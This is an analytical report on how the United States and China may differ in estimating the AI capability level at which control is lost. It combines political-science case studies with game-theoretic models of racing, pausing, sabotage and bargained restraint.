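The best-known comparison of expert views by country is old and concerns timing. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 machine learning researchers in 2016 for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* The median estimate of the time until an even chance of human-level AI was 28 years among those with first degrees from China and 76 years among those with first degrees from the United States. Forecasts everywhere have since become much shorter, but the gap shows that specialists with access to the same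 technical literature can differ by decades depending on where they trained. None of these surveys covered how capable a system must be before humans lose control of it.

### Whose estimate is the state's

This report has so far assigned each state a single threshold estimate, as if the state were a person. The political scientist Graham Allison questioned this way of treating states in *Essence of Decision* (1971), which explains the Cuban missile crisis in three ways. In the first, a government is a single actor that chooses the best means to its ends. In the second, its actions are the output of large organizations following their usual procedures. In the third, which political scientists call bureaucratic politics, officials with different jobs and interests bargain with each other, and the decision may be one that none of them wanted.

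If a state's policy results from bargaining within its government, its beliefs are harder to infer from its behavior. Suppose a country's science advisers want to stop AI development at once, its commerce ministry wants no limit, and the president settles on a six-month review of new models. A rival might conclude that this government sees a moderate danger some way off, although nobody in it believes that. American policy on chip exports has involved this kind of bargaining. AsiaOne notes that Bessent had voiced differences between the Treasury and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over the restrictions, but later played them down, saying everyone was following the president's instructions.

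In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game, in which a leader bargains with foreign counterparts at one table and domestic groups at the other. He called all the agreements that would win the necessary domestic support a country's "win-set". Two countries can reach a deal only where their win-sets overlap. A president might privately think that the danger is close and still be unable to accept a limit on AI, because the Senate would not ratify the treaty or because companies would fight it. China has no equivalent of the Senate vote, but Xi still depends on ministries, provinces and companies to carry out what he agrees to.

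A small win-set can help a negotiator, who can claim that further concessions would not pass at home. Governments therefore have a reason to exaggerate their domestic opposition, and a rival will tend to discount what they say about it. Putnam also distinguished between a government that breaks an agreement because it wants to and one that breaks it because it cannot get its own side to comply. The second case could easily arise with AI, since private companies build most AI systems. If an American company exceeded a limit that the president had accepted in good faith, officials in Beijing would have trouble telling this from deceit.

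### Stopping at home and attacking abroad

The people who decide when a country stops building AI are mostly different from those who would decide when to attack a rival's project. The table shows roughly how influence over each decision is likely to be divided in either country.

| Actor | When to stop building | When to attack a rival's project |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | Can order a halt, but rarely follows single training runs | Gives the order |
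| Intelligence services | Warn that rivals are catching up | Estimate how far the rival has come and what it intends |
| Military | Presses for systems that it wants to use | Prepares the options and judges whether they would work |
| Regulators | Can delay releases and set rules | Have almost no part |
| Laboratories | Decide run by run unless the government steps in | May advise on what the evidence means |
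| Public | Acts slowly, through opinion and, in the United States, elections | Probably learns of it afterwards |

A state can be permissive about its own AI projects and cautious about its rival's without any official being inconsistent, because different people judge them. Engineers who know their own safeguards assess the domestic projects, while intelligence officers, who are trained to consider the worst case and have much less information, assess the foreign ones.

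This also affects how much weight to give each public statement. Chen's ministry would probably help assess American AI projects before any Chinese sabotage, so his essay may be a better guide to what could provoke an attack than to when Chinese companies will stop. He worried about American models that find flaws in computer systems, and about adversaries who use AI for propaganda and spying. A ministry with those priorities might recommend acting against a model even if its operators controlled it perfectly. The *Qiushi* article is more relevant to restraint at home, if it is relevant to policy at all.

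The choice of Clayton to lead the Super Intelligence Force gives the head of the U.S. intelligence community a role in domestic AI policy. If the task force comes to advise on limits for American companies as well as on Chinese projects, the two estimates may converge. CNAS urges policymakers to simulate when and how Washington might act to keep China from reaching AGI. The Defense Department and the National Security Agency do not decide when OpenAI or Anthropic should pause, but Jacob Stokes of CNAS, a former White House official, has said they should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify action against China, which could extend to military strikes on Chinese data centers.

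### Team B, 1976

Who writes an estimate can change its conclusions, even when the evidence stays the same. In the mid-1970s, critics accused the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) of underrating the Soviet Union in its yearly estimates of Soviet nuclear forces. A board of outside advisers to President Gerald Ford proposed a competition. William Colby, the CIA director, resisted, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, approved it in 1976. The agency's analysts became Team A. Three panels of outsiders, together called Team B, wrote their own assessments from the same secret intelligence.

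Two of the panels examined Soviet air defenses and missile accuracy. The third examined Soviet aims. Its chairman, Richard Pipes, was a Harvard historian of Russia who took a dark view of the Soviet leadership, and its members, including the veteran official Paul Nitze, largely shared that view. They argued that the CIA counted weapons carefully but assumed that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. The panel judged that Moscow was seeking superiority and believed it could fight and win a nuclear war. The CIA remained responsible for the official estimate, but the version finished that December was gloomier about Soviet aims than earlier ones.

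Pipes reasonably objected to assuming that an adversary thinks like oneself, and shared-fate deterrence rests on a similar assumption. But the panel treated missing evidence as a sign of danger. It found no proof that the Soviet navy had a new way of detecting submarines without sound, yet suggested that the navy might already have deployed one. It also expected the Soviets to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984. They had 235, according to Anne Hessing Cahn's history of the episode, *Killing Detente* (1998).

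Evidence about the AI danger threshold is even thinner, so the choice of panel could matter more. An American president would probably get a lower estimate of the threshold from the heads of the leading AI laboratories than from economists who compare AI to electricity. A foreign government might learn more from the panel's list of members than from its published conclusions.

Team B's view did not immediately become policy. Jimmy Carter took office in January 1977 and signed an arms control treaty with Moscow in 1979. When Ronald Reagan became president in 1981, Pipes joined the National Security Council staff and Nitze became an arms negotiator. A Soviet analyst who dismissed the panel as outsiders in 1977 would have been right until Reagan took office.

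### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026

*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an analysis in Lawfare, concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice. It reports that an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the government would see leading AI models up to 30 days before release, and that the order disclaimed any licensing requirement. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. The analysis also reports that OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

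Anthropic had considered the models fit to release, but the Commerce Department overruled it and took them off the market for those 19 days. Allison's second explanation fits the government's use of export controls. The government had no law for withdrawing a dangerous AI model, but it had a well-used procedure for controlling exports, which Commerce ran.

We can learn much less from the episode about where Washington thinks the danger threshold lies. Export controls govern who may receive a technology. An analyst in Beijing could have concluded that American officials feared losing control of the models or feared what foreigners would do with them, or suspected that they wanted to show the laboratories who was in charge. The controls applied to models that Anthropic had already trained and released, so they are poor evidence of the level at which Washington would stop a company from building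 one. Three months later Trump was calling the fear of AI a hoax, so anyone who had taken the June order as proof that officials feared losing control would have had to explain why the president didn't share that fear.

### How one voice passes for policy

During the missile crisis that Allison studied, American officials made a dangerous mistake of this kind by treating a decision by local commanders as a decision by the Soviet state. On October 27, 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without approval from Moscow. Several of President Kennedy's advisers assumed that Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had ordered the attack and was escalating on purpose, and some of them favored an air strike in reply.

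With AI, the confusion is more likely to begin with words. Foreign readers can give an official-looking source more weight than readers at home do. American readers might mistake the *Qiushi* article for a decision by Xi. Chinese readers could likewise mistake Stokes's talk of strikes on data centers for the US government's view, though he had left the government and was speaking from a think tank. Reports that reach a foreign capital often don't explain the speaker's role.

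Officials also tend to quote whoever confirms what they already suspect. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) observes in its headline that each country sees the other as the problem. Someone in Washington who believes that China will never slow down can quote Zhipu, and someone who thinks that Beijing uses safety as a weapon can quote Xi on human control and point to the lack of a domestic pause. Chinese officials who consider Trump reckless can cite his September remarks. They may overlook the talks reported in Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026), in which officials from the two countries discussed guardrails even as Trump rejected them in public.

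A foreign ministry can reduce these errors by asking what each speaker controls. Zhipu's leaders can start a training run, so their plans are good evidence of what Zhipu will build but weak evidence of what Beijing would tolerate. Trump can order an attack or forbid one, so his passing comments matter even when they contradict his own agencies. Outsiders are least likely to see the estimate that matters most for an attack, which is the one intelligence officers would give the leader during a crisis.

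## Working through a case in which one state tolerates what the other fears

Suppose State B's intelligence officers tell their leader that State A is running a system at level 78, inside the disputed zone. Using the estimates from the earlier example, A puts the chance that this system has passed the danger threshold at 1.4 percent, and B puts it at 34.5 percent. Their next moves depend on what each stands to gain or lose.

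In this example, each state would lose 100 units in a catastrophe, and A would gain 5 units from running the system. B can sabotage the project, losing 15 units but removing 60 percent of the risk.

A expects to gain 5 and lose 1.4 on average, for a net gain of 3.6, so it proceeds. B gets nothing from A's system and expects to lose 34.5. If B attacks, it averts 60 percent of that loss, or 20.7, but loses 15 by attacking. It is still 5.7 better off, so it attacks.

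The table shows what happens if we change the beliefs and keep the payoffs.

| | B sees a 1.4 percent risk | B sees a 34.5 percent risk |
|---|---|---|
| A sees a 1.4 percent risk | A proceeds and B leaves it alone | A proceeds and B attacks |
| A sees a 34.5 percent risk | A stops | A stops |

If both states estimate the risk at 1.4 percent, B would gain only 0.8 from sabotage and lose 15 by carrying it out, so it does not attack. If both estimate it at 34.5 percent, A expects to end up 29.5 worse off by proceeding, so it stops and B has nothing to attack. The states also avoid conflict if they disagree but the project's owner is the more worried of the two.

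With these payoffs, A and B would not come into conflict if they shared the same estimate of the risk, because A proceeds only if it puts the risk below 5 percent and B attacks only if it puts the risk above 25 percent. This result depends on A's gain being small. If A's leaders valued the system at 40, they would proceed even at a shared estimate of 34.5 percent, and B would attack.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think leaders could come to value a system that highly. They recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were to fall behind a rival. They would prefer a limit near the three-in-a-million risk that the physicist Arthur Compton would accept before the first atomic test, when scientists worried that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere. A's 1.4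 percent is more than 4,000 times as high.

### What the example leaves out

The example simplifies the situation in several ways:

- A decides once, and can only run the system at 78 or stop. It can't run a weaker system or wait for better safeguards.
- Each state acts as a single person would and cares only about average outcomes, so a 1 percent chance of losing 100 counts the same as a certain loss of 1.
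- Both states know the project's level exactly, and a catastrophe would hurt them equally.
- A keeps its gain of 5 even if a catastrophe follows.
- Sabotage has a 60 percent chance of ending the project for good and otherwise does nothing. A loses only the project.
- Neither state changes its estimate after hearing the other's.
- B has no comparable project of its own.
- B fears loss of control but does not fear that A will use the system to dominate it.

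The example probably sets the cost of sabotage too low for two nuclear powers. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something "ostensibly harmless", though they think an attack would be more likely if the rival's AI systems were visibly improving themselves very fast. B gains only 5.7 by attacking, so an added 6 percent chance of a nuclear war as bad as the catastrophe would be enough to deter it. The disagreement makes such a war more likely, because A considers its system safe and would see the sabotage as unprovoked.

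Leaving out B's fear of domination matters even more. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Suppose domination would be a loss of 100 for B, the same as a catastrophe. If both states put the risk of losing control at 1.4 percent, B will still attack if it thinks there is more than about a 24 percent chance that A would use a working system to dominate it.

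Adding this fear therefore creates a conflict in a case where the two states agree about the danger threshold, and it gives B stronger reasons to attack where they disagree. A may also stand to gain more, since it would value dominating B, and might then accept more risk. States may sabotage each other without fearing either outcome. In the simplest game in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), the United States and China end up sabotaging each other, although both economies would grow most if they cooperated.

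Patell and Guest point out that a rival may doubt that AI could give the United States a decisive advantage, that the United States is on course to get one, or that it would use the advantage to destroy other states. If B gives each of these claims a 70 percent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all three are true is 34 percent and B attacks. If A could persuade B to lower only the last figure, about A's intentions, to 45 percent, the combined chance would fall to 22 percent and B would hold off. So A might not have to remove B's fear of domination completely.

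### Reckless or insincere

Even without a fear of domination, each state has grounds to think badly of the other. B's officials believe that any competent scientist would estimate the risk at level 78 to be roughly 34.5 percent. If A's scientists share that estimate, A's decision makes sense only if A values the system at more than 34.5, about seven times its actual value to A. B concludes that A's leaders are reckless, and can cite Hendrycks and colleagues' warning that governments might gamble in this way.

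A's officials believe that level 78 is safe. Suppose they think there is a 10 percent chance that B sincerely sees a serious danger there. They assume that B will certainly protest if it does, and that if it doesn't, there is still a 50 percent chance it will protest to slow a competitor and catch up. When B protests, their estimate of the chance that it is sincere rises only to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.45), or about 18 percent. A will probably call B's fear a pretext, and on A's own assumptions this is the more likely explanation.

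Officials and journalists made accusations like these in September 2026. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that Amodei's essay calling for a global slowdown also urged Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. Beijing was responding to this essay when it complained of "fearmongering", and the state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". SCSP's *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026) reports that Trump called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would only benefit China. Trump and the Chinese critics each thought the warnings were a trick that favored the other's country.

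Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) offers some evidence for the charge of pretext. It alleges an "ulterior motive" of keeping control of the market, and notes that the companies asking for a slowdown were still adding computing power, building new models and preparing to sell shares. But these facts also fit a sincere fear, because a company that expects its rivals to continue may continue too, even if it would prefer that everyone stopped. Someone who feared both loss of control and a Chinese lead could also have written what Amodei wrote.

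The charge of recklessness is harder to find in Chinese sources. The Global Times reporter Chen Qingrui comes closest in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (2026). Chen faults senior American policymakers for weighing safety against the need to stay ahead and argues that even a winner could not escape the risks. Within a week, the same newspaper accused some Americans of inventing a danger and others of neglecting one. Qi reconciles the two charges in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (2026) by quoting Chinese experts who think both American camps want to contain China.

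The episode only partly matches the example, because the loudest warning came from the head of a company and neither government was asking the other to stop a particular project. But it shows how readily both governments look for a hidden motive behind a warning about AI, which suggests they would be likely to distrust one from a rival state.

### Why B's fear restrains only B

A would suffer from a catastrophe as much as B would, but it weighs that loss by its own risk estimate of 1.4 percent. B's estimate affects A's decision only if it changes A's own estimate or leads B to do something that A cares about.

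Under MAIM, the threat of sabotage is supposed to make A care. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state can expect to lose its project if any rival thinks the risk unacceptable, which would let the most frightened state set the limit for everyone. In the example the threat fails, because even if A is certain that B will attack, A has a 40 percent chance of keeping a project worth 3.6, so proceeding is still worth 1.44 on average. To deter A, an attack would have to do more than 1.44 in harm beyond the loss of the project, for instance by wrecking data centers that A uses for other work.

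A's suspicion that B is only pretending to be afraid weakens the threat further. If B were pretending, it would not accept a loss of 15 from carrying out sabotage to avert a loss of 0.8. So if A thinks there is an 18 percent chance that B's fear is genuine, it expects an attack with the same probability. The extra damage would then have to be about 18 units to deter A, roughly twelve times as much as when A took the threat seriously.

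B's fear restrains its own projects, at least at first. Suppose B could also run a system at level 78 and gain 5 from it. If A had no such system, B would expect to end up 29.5 worse off and would hold back. But if A is running one and B cannot stop it, B's restraint may look pointless. If the danger threshold is below 78, A's system has already passed it and B's would add little harm, and if the threshold is above 78, both systems are safe. Either way, B gains 5 by going ahead, although it still thinks there is a 34.5 percent chance of catastrophe.

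*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) uses a similar assumption in its model. If either country speeds up development at the expense of safety, both suffer the full loss from the added risk, and that loss is no larger if the second country speeds up too. In every game the paper analyzes, a country that expects its rival to speed up wants to do the same.

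The assumption may be wrong. If each system could escape independently of the other, then by B's estimate its own system would raise the total risk by 22.6 percentage points, far too much for a gain of 5 points. The actual increase probably lies between the two cases, because the systems would share some weaknesses but differ in their safeguards. B should join in only if it thinks its own system would add less than 5 points of risk. A government under pressure from its companies and its military could easily persuade itself that the figure is that low.

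Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider a similar argument, that once a rival is racing, most of the risk exists whatever a state does. They reply that no rival is certain to race, and that a state can make a race less likely by holding back. The reply is weaker here because A is running a system it thinks is safe, and would probably do so whether or not B held back. B still has a reason to hold back, because if it runs a system at a level it has just called deadly, A will take this as proof that B never believed its own warnings, and will have more reason to hurry toward its own stopping line.

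### A price for stopping

The two states could still make a deal. B's best alternative is sabotage, with an expected loss of 28.8, of which 15 comes from the sabotage itself and 13.8 from the remaining risk. B would therefore give up as much as 28.8 for A to stop. A needs at most 3.6, the value it puts on proceeding, and less if it expects an attack. If B gave A 16, B would be 12.8 better off and A 12.4 better off. Bargaining theories of war start from the same observation, that because fighting causes losses, both sides can do better by settling.

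The two states would not have to agree about the threshold before making a deal. A would give up what it considers a small benefit to relieve B of what B considers a large danger. In return, B could offer trade concessions, access to technology or limits on its own weapons.

An offer to pay might also answer the charge that the stated fear is a pretext. A state that privately put the risk at 1.4 percent would not pay 16 to remove it, unless it wanted to hold A back for some other reason. A could learn more from such an offer than from repeated protests. The proposals of September 2026 contained no comparable payment. Amodei wanted China to cooperate on slowing down but also wanted to keep advanced chips from it. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, quoted by ABC News, asked what cooperation could look like on those terms.

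One obstacle to a deal is that B can't be sure A will keep its promise. If A took the 16 and continued in secret, it would end up with 19.6. B can foresee this, so it won't pay. Hendrycks and colleagues call treaties without verification "toothless" because each side fears the other's secret work and carries on. Fairly weak inspection might solve this part of the problem. If B could withhold the whole payment whenever it caught A cheating, A would do better to stop once the chance of being caught exceeded about 23 percent. But A also has to trust B, which could stop paying once A's team had dispersed and A had lost its lead.

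Both promises become less reliable over time. Patell and Guest identify two difficulties with promises not to dominate others, and a promise to stop development would face similar ones. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that penalties that would deter a state today may matter little to it once AI has made it far richer and stronger. The second, the type shift problem, is that a state's intentions can change when its leaders are replaced or change their minds, so B might trust the president who signed the agreement but doubt the next one.

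A deal would also reward states for pretending to be reckless. Patell and Guest discuss the opposite deception, in which an aggressive state feigns restraint until it is strong enough to break its word. Here, a state that privately agreed with B about the danger would stop at 78 without any payment. If it kept building data centers and talked as dismissively about the risk as A does, it could collect 16 for giving up a project it never meant to finish. A could also claim to value its system at 25, and B would struggle to disprove it.

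B would have to allow for such bluffs when setting its price. If it thought only half of the states demanding payment would go ahead without it, it would offer no more than half of 28.8, or 14.4. If it thought fewer than one in eight would, its highest offer would be less than the 3.6 that a truly permissive state may need, and the deal would fail even when the danger was real by B's estimate. Payment could also invite further demands, from A when it was ready to run a system at 79, or from other countries that had seen A being paid.

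B could refuse to pay and wait to see whether A goes ahead, but if A were not bluffing, B would face the risk it wanted to avoid. Bluffing is also dangerous for A, because the more convincingly A acts as though it will run the system, the more reason B has to sabotage the project before any money changes hands.

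## What formal models of the AI race predict when beliefs differ

Game theorists have built models of the AI race that are more general than the example of A and B, in which states or companies choose how fast to go and how much risk to take. Most of these models assume that the rivals agree about the danger. Dropping that assumption usually makes restraint harder to sustain. The size of this effect depends largely on whether a state that holds back makes a catastrophe less likely or merely leaves its rival to cause it.

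*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a skill level and chooses how many precautions to take, knowing that they will slow it down. The probability of disaster depends only on the winner's precautions. Disaster is more likely when rivalry is fiercer and, surprisingly, when teams have more information. Suppose there are two teams, each considers the other's success as bad as a disaster, and skill varies over the same range as precautions. The probability of disaster is 50 percent if nobody knows any team's skill, but 67 percent if each team knows its own, because a team that knows it is weak cuts its precautions to compensate. The model assumes that all teams agree on how dangerous a given level of precautions is, even when they don't know each other's skill.

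### Why a shared catastrophe might not deter

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a catastrophe may fail to deter either side precisely because both would suffer it. Two states race to deploy AGI, and the game ends when one of them does. The leader pays an investment cost *I* and receives a prize *V* if the system is safe, which it is with probability π. If the system is unsafe, both states suffer ruin, a loss of *D*. In a race where the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

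leader = π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

follower = −(1 − π)*D*

A state prefers to lead whenever the first payoff is larger. Both payoffs include the expected loss from ruin, (1 − π)*D*, so subtracting the second from the first cancels it and leaves π*V* − *I*. The state therefore deploys once the prize is worth more than *I* / π, however large the loss from ruin would be. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

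Suppose the investment costs 10, ruin would mean a loss of 100, and the system has a 90 percent chance of being safe. The deployment threshold here is a prize value rather than a capability level, and for a racing state it is 10 / 0.9, or 11.1. A state with no rival would wait until the prize was worth 22.2, enough to cover both the investment and the expected loss from ruin. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If the prize is worth 15, a state that deploys expects to lose 6.5, but it expects to lose 10 if its rival deploys first, so it deploys. If ruin were ten times worse, the state with no rival would wait for a prize of 122.2, while the racing state would still deploy at 11.1.

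Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that doesn't attack can expect to survive, so fear of retaliation counts fully against attacking. Holding back in the AGI race doesn't protect a state in the same way, because a rival's accident would be just as deadly to it as its own.

The cancellation works even if the two states disagree about the danger, because each compares leading with following using its own estimates. Ruin drops out of that comparison as long as the state thinks the risk is the same whoever deploys. Tan assumes that ruin is equally bad for both states and leaves unequal losses for later work, but unequal losses would not change the threshold, for the same reason. With the risks of 1.4 and 34.5 percent from the earlier example, the permissive state would deploy at 10.1 and the cautious one at 15.3. The cautious state waits longer only because it thinks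 it is less likely to collect the prize.

### The saviour premium

A state may think that its own system would be safer than its rival's. Ruin then no longer cancels, because the state expects more of it from following than from leading. The advantage of leading becomes:

(own π)*V* − *I* + *D*(own π − rival's π)

Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium", the reduction in expected ruin that a state believes it would achieve by deploying before its rival. If the state puts its own chance of safety at 0.90 and its rival's at 0.85, the premium is 100 × 0.05, or 5. The deployment threshold then falls from 11.1 to (10 − 5) / 0.9, or 5.6.

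With these beliefs, the worse the state considers ruin to be, the more willing it is to deploy. If the loss from ruin were 200 instead of 100, the threshold would be zero, and the state would deploy a worthless system to stop its rival from deploying a slightly more dangerous one. Both states can reason this way at the same time, although they can't both be right about whose system is safer. Tan sees the same logic in the public statements of Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who have each justified building advanced AI partly by the need to keep less careful or less trustworthy developers from building it first.

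This disagreement is about the two states' safeguards. A government gets a large saviour premium if it fears only its rival's AI, but none if it distrusts all advanced AI equally, however low it places the danger threshold.

Tan also doubts that a "warning shot", an accident short of catastrophe, would slow the race. If the accident raised the estimated cost of ruin from 100 to 150, the threshold for a state with saviour beliefs would fall further, from 5.6 to 2.8. But an accident could also make a state less confident in its own engineers. If it lowered the state's estimate of its own chance of safety to 0.85, the premium would vanish and the threshold would rise to 11.8.

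### If the rival might hold back

Both the cancellation and the saviour premium assume that if one state holds back, the other will deploy anyway. Let *q* be the probability that it does. A state that holds back then expects to lose only *q*(1 − rival's π)*D*, and its deployment threshold becomes:

[*I* + (1 − own π)*D* − *q*(1 − rival's π)*D*] / own π

The table uses the same costs as before and changes only *q*.

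| Chance that the rival deploys anyway | Threshold if both systems are 90 percent safe | Threshold if own is 90 and rival's 85 percent safe |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 11.1 | 5.6 |
| 90 percent | 12.2 | 7.2 |
| 50 percent | 16.7 | 13.9 |
| 0 percent | 22.2 | 22.2 |

When the two systems are equally safe, any chance that the rival will hold back restores some deterrence. At 90 percent, making ruin ten times worse raises the threshold from 12.2 to 22.2. A state with saviour beliefs needs more reassurance, because a worse catastrophe gives it a reason to wait only if it believes the rival is less than two-thirds likely to deploy.

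Delay can also reduce the risk when the rival is certain to deploy eventually. In Tan's model, safety improves with research time, but Tan compares the payoffs of leading and following at the same moment. If the rival would wait until its system was 95 percent safe, the threshold for a state whose own system is 90 percent safe would be 16.7 instead of 11.1. Tan accepts a version of this point and expects a leader to slow down if reliable monitoring shows that its rival is far behind. But near the end of the race, the same monitoring could alarm a lagging state into deploying an unsafe system first.

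Sharing the prize would restrain even a state that saw no danger. In Tan's formula, giving the follower a third of the prize would raise the threshold from 11.1 to 33.3, the point at which deployment would benefit the two states taken together. With the saviour beliefs above, the threshold would rise only to 15.8. Both figures hold only if the follower trusts the winner to share.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race between two firms in which slowing down can lower the risk of disaster. The firms adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both face a chance of disaster that tends to grow with the gap. Fudenberg and Koh think the model might also apply to the United States and China.

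In this model, a single number, the effective hazard, measures the danger of an all-out race. With the values in one example, a hazard below 0.5 makes permanent restraint impossible. Between 0.5 and 1, the firms may settle into either a race or a safe common pace, and above 1 an unconditional race is no longer stable. At 0.9, each firm would earn 0.400 per unit of its initial profit if both kept to the safe pace, and 0.345 if both raced. But a firm with a small lead would earn only 0.340 if it slowed down while its rival kept racing, so if its rival races, it races too.

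Both firms in this model observe the same safety level and the same hazard. If one firm believed the hazard was 0.3, it would expect to earn 0.435 by racing, whatever the other did, and would abandon the safe pace. It would do so however high the other firm's estimate of the hazard was. If the firms also disagreed about how far safety research had come, they would disagree about which pace was safe.

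Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes restraint harder, since a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues find that information about capabilities increases the danger, but the teams in their model choose their precautions once and can't punish a rival that speeds up.

### When the leader pauses and the laggard races

Roussel and colleagues give each of two states a choice between racing and pausing. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but if it wins there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. Pausing means taking every precaution, and a state that pauses may still win, safely. The authors name four possible outcomes:

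- *Safe Harmony*, in which both states pause
- *Preemption*, in which both race
- *Trust*, in which they either both pause or both race, depending on what each expects of the other
- *Subversion*, in which the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races

Which one occurs depends on the size of the lead and on *C*, the harm from a catastrophe relative to a safe win worth 1. The table applies their formulas to a race in which the winner takes everything and a lead matters a lot.

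| Outcome | States are level | Frontrunner has a 90 percent chance of winning if both pause |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | *C* below 1.6 | *C* below 1.0 |
| Subversion | Never | *C* from 1.0 to 3.7 |
| Trust | *C* from 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
| Safe Harmony | *C* above 8.9 | *C* above 3.7 |

Suppose the frontrunner has that 90 percent chance of winning and both states set *C* at 2. By racing, the laggard raises its chance of winning from 10 to 33 percent. The frontrunner still prefers to pause, because pausing keeps a 67 percent chance of a safe win and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 15 to 5 percent. The laggard has so little to lose that it accepts a risk the frontrunner rejects. The two states agree about the danger, but an outsider who saw only one of them pause might conclude that they disagreed.

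Roussel and colleagues give both states the same *C* and only conjecture that differing beliefs would matter. But each state's choice depends on its own payoffs, so we can use a different value of *C* for each state in the model's formulas. Suppose a permissive state sets *C* at 0.5 and a cautious state sets it at 5.

If the states are level, both race. The permissive state races whatever its rival does, and the cautious state would pause if its rival did but won't pause alone. If the cautious state had set *C* at 10, it would have paused while its rival raced, which never happens between level states with the same *C*.

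A large lead changes the result. If the cautious state is far ahead, it pauses and the permissive one races. If the permissive state is far ahead, a mutual pause becomes possible, because a state that is likely to win anyway has little reason to neglect safety. Disagreement does less harm in this model when the less worried state leads. This assumes that a pause means slow, safe development that can still win the race. A permissive frontrunner would be less willing to pause if it had to give up its chance of winning.

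Two states can also agree on how bad a catastrophe would be (*C*) but disagree on how likely it is, as A and B do. Suppose two evenly matched states both set *C* at 10, and racing gives them the same boost as before. If one believes racing carries a 1.4 percent risk of catastrophe, it races, because it would join a pause only if *C* were about 27 or more. If the other believes the risk is 34.5 percent, it pauses even though its rival is racing.

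Roussel and colleagues argue that governments and the public increasingly see loss of control as costly, which should make a moratorium more likely. They cite expert statements, polls of Americans, and the AI safety institutes that governments began founding in late 2023. But if fear grows in only one country, that country may pause while its rival keeps racing. When two evenly matched states both start with *C* at 0.5, raising one state's figure to 5 changes nothing, and raising it to 10 leads that state to pause alone.

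### RAND's models and the assumption of shared perceptions

In their 2025 RAND Corporation model, Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and perceive the same risks and benefits. Each country chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. If either accelerates, both suffer the same expected loss. The outcome depends on whether that loss is larger than what a country gains by accelerating alone.

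Suppose first place is worth 100 and second place nothing, and a country that holds back while its rival accelerates has a 30 percent chance of arriving first. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance from 50 to 70 percent, which is worth 20. If both countries estimate the shared loss at 10, they are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If both estimate it at 30, mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable. The table shows what happens when one country estimates 10 and the other 30.

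| | Payoff expected by a country that puts the loss at 10 | Payoff expected by a country that puts the loss at 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 50 | 50 |
| It accelerates alone | 60 | 40 |
| Only its rival accelerates | 20 | 0 |
| Both accelerate | 40 | 20 |

The less worried country accelerates whatever its rival does. The more worried country would hold back if it could count on its rival to do the same, but it can't, so it accelerates too. In this case, one less worried country is enough to start a race, and each country ends up worse off, by its own estimate, than if both had held back. Abraham and colleagues list differing perceptions among the limitations of their model and expect them to change countries' choices, but don't work out how.

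In Roussel and colleagues' model, by contrast, a sufficiently frightened state pauses alone, because a paused state that wins prevents the catastrophe. Holding back alone has no such benefit in the RAND model.

Abraham and colleagues also analyze a longer race in which countries earn returns each round, and it suggests that restraint may be possible without agreement. If each round has a 10 percent chance of producing AGI and countries keep the same pace throughout, the less worried country would match its rival's restraint if doing so earned it about 1.1 more per round than accelerating. Trade benefits that depended on restraint might be enough. If countries can also punish a rival that speeds up, restraint can last even when accelerating yields more for a round or two.

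Root is less optimistic about repeated play. Root starts with a simple game that ends in mutual sabotage, then adds repeated rounds, preemptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible, and finds that each addition makes the rivalry less stable. Only the last version, in which risks such as misuse and misalignment accumulate over time, could create conditions for cooperation. A country that did not believe in those risks would presumably act as it would in one of the earlier versions.

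### Choosing between the models

Formal models can show which beliefs would have to change for restraint to hold, but they help much less in determining which of them describes the actual race. Tan points out that the United States and China accelerated in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of catastrophe, as the cancellation effect predicts. Yet two countries in the RAND model would do the same if both thought the danger was modest, as would governments that had never considered loss of control.

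The best test would be a case where one side became more afraid and nothing else changed. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 are fairly close to that. If the risk of shared ruin canceled out of each company's decision completely, neither would have had a reason to wait while its competitors carried on. But both pauses were short, and a company that delays a training run by six weeks risks much less than a state that gives up the race.

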